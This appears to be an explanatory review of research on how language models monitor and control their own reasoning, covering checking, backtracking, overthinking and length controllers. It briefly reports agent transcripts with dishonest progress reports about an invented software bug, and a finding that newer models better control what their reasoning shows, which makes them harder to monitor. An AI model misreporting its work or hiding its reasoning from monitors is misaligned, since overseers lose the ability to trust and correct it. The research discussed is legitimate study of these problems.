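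Gurnee and colleagues have a weaker answer to Hoel's point about layers. They concede that they drew the line between the workspace and the final output layers partly after seeing the data, without a principled definition. Hoel also cites an early analysis of open models by someone else, which did not find the sharp division into three groups of layers reported for Sonnet 4.5. He does not rely on it heavily, and Gurnee and colleagues note that the division is more gradual in some models. If the division turns out to be rare, the comparison with a brain's workspace will be weaker. The swap results would still hold, because they do not depend on sharp boundaries.

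### Steering without being told to

In the experiments on control, the model received instructions on what to do with its internal states. Sometimes it also brought information into the J-space without being told to, because it needed the information to answer a question. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places without any numbers appearing in the J-space. When it was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and the model used them to answer.

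Managing one's own reasoning also requires acting without being asked when something goes wrong. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then wrote the start of its answer so that it chose the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the J-space, a possible warning signal, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option. When the prewritten answer instead contained a factual error or gave someone else an obviously wrong preference, the model corrected itself or stopped in nearly every case, with no instruction to check. That is unprompted control, but the model was correcting text already written and may not have needed to observe its internal state.

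Training can also make useful internal content appear without a prompt. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles that suited the situation. They then tested it without interruptions on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. The training had therefore changed the model's behavior by changing what it silently represented. But a learned habit of thinking about honesty in such situations could produce this result even if the model never noticed a fault in its own reasoning.

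A direct test would replace a correct intermediate result with a wrong one while the model worked on a longer problem, without telling the model that anything might be wrong. If the model monitors and controls its reasoning, it should go back and check more often than after an equally large but harmless change. The two-step questions came close to this test, and in most cases the model continued from the false step. But the model had to answer immediately, so it had no chance to reconsider.

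## Deciding when to check, change approach or stop

A model that reasons in writing has a chance to reconsider, which it did not have in the two-step questions about the J-space. It can recheck a result, drop an approach or decide that it has done enough. Reasoning models now often do all three, though not always at the right time.

### Four habits in a written trace

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) studies four habits. *Checking* means comparing a result with what the problem requires. *Backtracking* means giving up a failed approach and trying another. *Setting a subgoal* means naming an intermediate result to reach first. *Working backwards* means starting from the goal and asking what would produce it.

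They test models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The invented trace below makes 32 from 3, 4, 25 and 30, assuming that the solver must use every number once.

| Line of the trace | Habit |
|---|---|
| 25 + 3 + 4 = 32. | None, ordinary calculation |
| But that leaves out 30, and I need all four numbers. | Checking |
| Adding to 25 won't work, so I'll try multiplying. | Backtracking |
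| 32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers would have to make 8. | Working backwards |
| First, make 8 from 3, 25 and 30. | Setting a subgoal |
| 30 − 25 + 3 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32. | None, ordinary calculation |
| That uses each number once and gives 32. | Checking |

Checking is a form of monitoring, and backtracking is a form of control. Setting subgoals and working backwards are closer to planning. The rules for labelling traces in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) count noticing a failure as checking and only the change of direction as backtracking. These labels depend on wording, however, and a model can write "that gives 32" without having compared anything.

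### Why the same training helped one model more

Gandhi and colleagues gave two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Qwen checked and backtracked before the training, while Llama rarely did, so the training had less of this behavior to strengthen in Llama.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display the habits, then gave it the same reinforcement learning as before. Llama then did as well as Qwen or better. Fine-tuning on placeholder text of the same length left it at 30 to 35%, so longer answers alone did not help. Examples that displayed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

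That last result resembles the maze experiments, in which records of the wrong search improved performance. Here, though, reinforcement learning followed the examples, and because it rewarded correct answers, it could turn an imitated habit into a useful one. When the examples contained all four habits, this training strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. On this puzzle, reacting to failed attempts apparently helped more than laying out steps in advance.

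Models can also learn the habits from ordinary text, although the habits were rare in the 200,000 mathematical documents that Gandhi and colleagues examined. The researchers selected documents that contained the habits, rewrote them as worked problems, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Llama then gained about as much from reinforcement learning as Qwen had. Training on similar documents without the habits helped little.

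Late in its training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one solution after another until it found the right one. Counting such remarks would show less checking, even though the model still stopped at the correct answer.

### Learning when to use a skill

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. They compared nine reasoning models, each with the base model it was made from. For each pair, a program sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories. The researchers then trained a vector for each category that pushes the base model towards that kind of reasoning step when added to its hidden states.

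In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the text while the reasoning model reads along. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, its internal state determines which vector to add. Venhoff and colleagues measure how much of the benefit of training this recovers:

recovery = (hybrid's accuracy − base model's accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − base model's accuracy).

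The table gives four of the results on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitating DeepSeek R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
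| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Over three mathematics tests, recovery averaged 76% for the four models trained only by reinforcement learning and 11% for the four trained only by imitation. The hybrids based on reinforcement learning needed a vector on only 5 to 12% of tokens. In two of these hybrids, choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20 and 28%. Adding vectors at random positions cut it to 28% in the larger model and below zero in the smaller one, so both the kind of step and its timing mattered.

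These results support the argument for models trained purely by reinforcement learning. But the hybrid needs a complete reasoning model to supply the timing, so what that model has learned about timing may be complicated. The two largest such hybrids also recovered only 49 to 60% on the harder tests. The rest may be new skills, or the vectors may be too crude to bring out existing ones. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that crude vectors could also explain the low figures for imitation. Some of their categories are kinds of calculation, so the result concerns reasoning in general more than checking or changing course.

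### Long reasoning about easy questions

In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 33 models simple questions, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre rod is. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, had answered most of these questions correctly in all eight attempts. Some of the 33 models can also answer with their reasoning switched off.

| Model | Reasoning tokens per easy question | Accuracy | Accuracy with reasoning off |
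|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 154 | 97.1% | not applicable |
| o3 | 235 | 97.5% | not applicable |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 706 | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1,632 | 98.3% | 96.9% |
| Magistral Small | 3,303 | 95.7% | not applicable |

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning does not improve performance on easy questions. That is slightly too strong, since Claude Sonnet 4 made about a quarter as many errors with reasoning on. Still, the gain is small for the amount of extra reasoning. The models do adjust to difficulty. On a set of hard problems, o3 used about 27 times as many tokens as on the easy questions, and Magistral used about five times as many. The problem with Magistral is that it uses several thousand tokens even on the easy questions.

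Models can also abandon a correct answer if they keep reasoning. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tracked the accuracy of six open models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, as they reasoned. All six continued well past their peak accuracy and finished 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below it. These figures probably overstate what better stopping could achieve, because the researchers could find each peak by looking back over the whole trace, while a model has to decide when to stop without knowing which of its answers is right.

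Models sometimes keep reasoning after they have the information they need to stop. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes tests with questions that lacked a necessary premise. The models identified the gap early but kept speculating about what the user had meant.

### Dropping a good approach too soon

On hard problems, a model can waste just as much effort by jumping between approaches. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, studied QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek R1 on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The models changed approach far more often in wrong answers than in right ones, and more than 70% of the wrong answers included at least one line of thought that could have led to the solution. In one example, QwQ began with a workable idea, dropped it after 411 tokens, and wrote another 7,270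 tokens before guessing.

The 70% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Two other language models, given the correct answer, judged whether each line of thought was sound. In a test on lines of thought that had led to wrong answers, the judges accepted about 18%. If such mistakes were independent, an answer with six unsound lines of thought would have a roughly 70% chance (1 − 0.82⁶) of containing at least one that the judges accepted.

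A second experiment is more convincing because it changed the models' behaviour. During the first 600 tokens of each line of thought, the software subtracted 3 from the scores of switching words such as "alternatively", which divides the odds of choosing them by about 20. QwQ's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. The penalty cut DeepSeek R1's use of switching words by more than half, but its accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%. Many of R1's switches therefore seem to have made little difference to its accuracy. Prompting R1 to complete every idea did not help, as its accuracy was 72.4%.

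*SmartSwitch* (2025) likewise found that models switched approaches too hastily more often on harder problems and in wrong answers. But discouraging all switches would be a poor general remedy, because models also persist with bad approaches. In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) cite a study in which models lost nearly 20% of their performance after a poor start and rarely recovered through later refinement. A fixed penalty on words that signal a switch applies whether or not the current approach is promising, so the model still needs to judge that itself.

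### Predicting effort and success

A model could avoid some of this waste by estimating how hard a problem is before starting. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) had models with 8 billion parameters label each question as fast or slow. Software then used a plain prompt for the fast questions and a prompt with several stages of reasoning for the slow ones.

Llama-3-8B was bad at choosing when to use the longer prompt. On CorrectBench, which tests whether a model can find and correct errors, it scored 68.1% when every question got the longer prompt and 57.3% when it chose which prompt to use. Elenjical and colleagues suspect that it relied on surface features and treated short questions as easy. Qwen3-8B scored 82.6% either way. Both models' predictions affected what happened next only because the software enforced them.

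Strong models can also misjudge how much reasoning a weaker one needs. In *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6-Luna read the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as it appeared and decided when to hurry or stop it. The smaller model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 50% to 30%. GPT-5.6-Luna might judge its own reasoning better, but the result suggests that being good at mathematics is not enough to judge when another model should stop.

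None of these experiments tests whether a model can predict its own success. A model that does this well would solve about 70% of the problems it gives a 70% chance of solving, and about 20% of those it gives a 20% chance. One prompt in *Think²* has the model give a confidence score, but only as the last step, too late to guide most of its work. A better test would adapt the one in which three-year-olds could skip questions. The model would state its chance of solving each problem, then either attempt it or skip it for a small penalty. Later, it would have to attempt the problems it had skipped.

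### Prompts, controllers and a charge for length

In *Think²*, Elenjical and colleagues instructed the model to plan its approach, monitor its work and evaluate the result. They compared this longer prompt with a plain request and with a request to reason step by step.

| Model and test | Plain request | Step by step | Plan, monitor, evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, school mathematics | 80.7% | 78.0% | 69.6% |
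| Llama-3-8B, finding and correcting errors | 52.9% | 75.0% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | 91.7% | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, finding and correcting errors | 79.0% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | 4.8% | 4.9% | 5.9% |

Llama, which had no special training in reasoning, did worse on school mathematics with the stages than without them. Qwen3-8B, which had such training, did about equally well either way. Its scores on competition mathematics are too low to show much about the stages' effect. Replies were limited to 2,048 tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B solved 63% of AIME 2024 problems when it could write about 12,000 tokens.

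Elenjical and colleagues also report a threefold increase in successful self-correction. With the staged prompt, Qwen3-8B corrected 12 of 24 errors, compared with 7 of 43 with the other prompts. Among those, the step-by-step prompt led it to correct 3 of 12, and these samples are too small to establish that the staged prompt works better. People who compared the traces found the staged ones more trustworthy, but that may only reflect how the traces read.

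MetaCtrl instead leaves the reasoning model unchanged and adds a separate model with 4 billion parameters to control it. At the ends of paragraphs, the controller reads the reasoning so far and chooses whether to let it continue, ask for a more concise continuation, skip unnecessary steps or stop. Wen and colleagues trained the controller by reinforcement learning. A wrong answer earns −1, and a correct one earns

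1 + 0.5 × (longest − length) / (longest − shortest),

where "longest" and "shortest" refer to the correct attempts at the same problem. Correct attempts of 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens would earn 1.5, 1.375 and 1, so a short wrong answer never beats a long correct one.

Before this training, 87% of the controller's decisions on the hardest level of MATH-500 problems were instructions to be concise. Afterwards, 77% let the reasoning continue. The table gives averages over four tests in mathematics and science.

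| Reasoning model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with MetaCtrl | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% | 59.0% | 47% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | 50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | 54% |

All four models had already learned to reason at length, and the controller roughly halved their output without a clear loss of accuracy. The evidence that it improved accuracy is weaker. The 32B model did not improve, and the 7B model's gain on AIME 2024 amounts to two problems out of 30. The controller also cannot trigger a check or a new approach, so the experiment tests control over how much a model thinks and provides little evidence about how to respond to errors.

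Developers can also build the trade-off into the reasoning model by charging for length during training. Oh and Gobet describe a method from 2024 that applies the value of computation to each chain of thought:

reward = ln(chance of the correct answer with the chain) − ln(chance without it) − γ × number of tokens.

Suppose the penalty per token, γ, is 0.001, so a 500-token chain has a penalty of 0.5. If the chain raises the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 80%, the reward is 1.39 − 0.5 = 0.89. If it raises the chance from 95% to 99%, the reward is 0.04 − 0.5 = −0.46. Models trained this way learned to write longer chains for harder problems.

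Pushing a model too hard to be brief can easily reduce its accuracy. When Wen and colleagues doubled MetaCtrl's bonus for short answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 56.7% to 30.7%. They also tested CoT-Valve, which retrains the reasoning model to write shorter chains without penalizing each token. It halved the 7B model's output but lowered its average accuracy from 53.3% to 48.0%. Aggarwal and colleagues tried several remedies, including changes to the training reward, and found that they often improved results on easy questions but worsened them on hard ones, or the reverse.

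For models that already reason at length, the best-supported gain is shorter reasoning at about the same accuracy. Staged prompts have not clearly made these models more accurate, and training them to reason briefly needs careful balancing.

### When "wait" responds to an error

In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), 71% of 312 long traces from a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 contained "wait", "actually" or a similar phrase. Those traces were 12% less accurate than the others. The phrases may have caused errors, or the model may have written them because the problems were hard. They may also have been a habit unrelated to errors, since training that rewards whole chains reinforces every phrase in a successful chain.

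A model's wording is an unreliable guide to whether it is correcting itself. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that newer models are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A test of self-correction should therefore check whether the model recovers from a mistake, as well as what it writes.

To test whether errors prompt a model to check its work, experimenters could plant mistakes in its written reasoning, as in the test suggested for results inside the network. In the Countdown trace, they might change "30 − 25 + 3 = 8" to "30 − 25 + 3 = 7", or harmlessly to "3 + 30 − 25 = 8". If the model checked the line after 60% of the errors and 55% of the harmless changes, it would mostly be checking out of habit. If it checked after only 10% of the harmless changes, the errors would be prompting the checks. The planted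 mistakes should be ones the model made in other attempts, because an error that looks out of place could prompt a check for that reason alone.

| Intervention | Expected if "wait" is a habit | Expected if it responds to errors |
|---|---|---|
| Plant an error | About as many checks as after a harmless change | More checks, mostly of the altered line |
| Insert "wait" after a correct line | The model often changes the line | The model confirms the line and moves on |
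| Block "wait" and similar words after a planted error | The model corrects as many errors as before, or as few | The model checks in other words, or corrects fewer errors |
| Suppress the internal activity that precedes "wait" | The word disappears but corrections do not | Corrections become rarer, while ordinary calculation is unaffected |

Researchers have already used some of these tools for other purposes. Wang and colleagues suppressed switching words and described a method that inserts "Wait" when a model tries to finish too early. Venhoff and colleagues cite a study of the internal features that come before "wait" and how those features affect the reasoning that follows. Combining these methods with planted errors would show whether "wait" is related to detecting a mistake.

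A similar test would work for stopping. Experimenters could give a model two nearly finished traces of the same length, one with a correct answer and one with a subtle error, and let it decide whether to continue. A model that stops by habit would stop equally often in both cases, while one that monitors its work would continue longer on the trace with the error.
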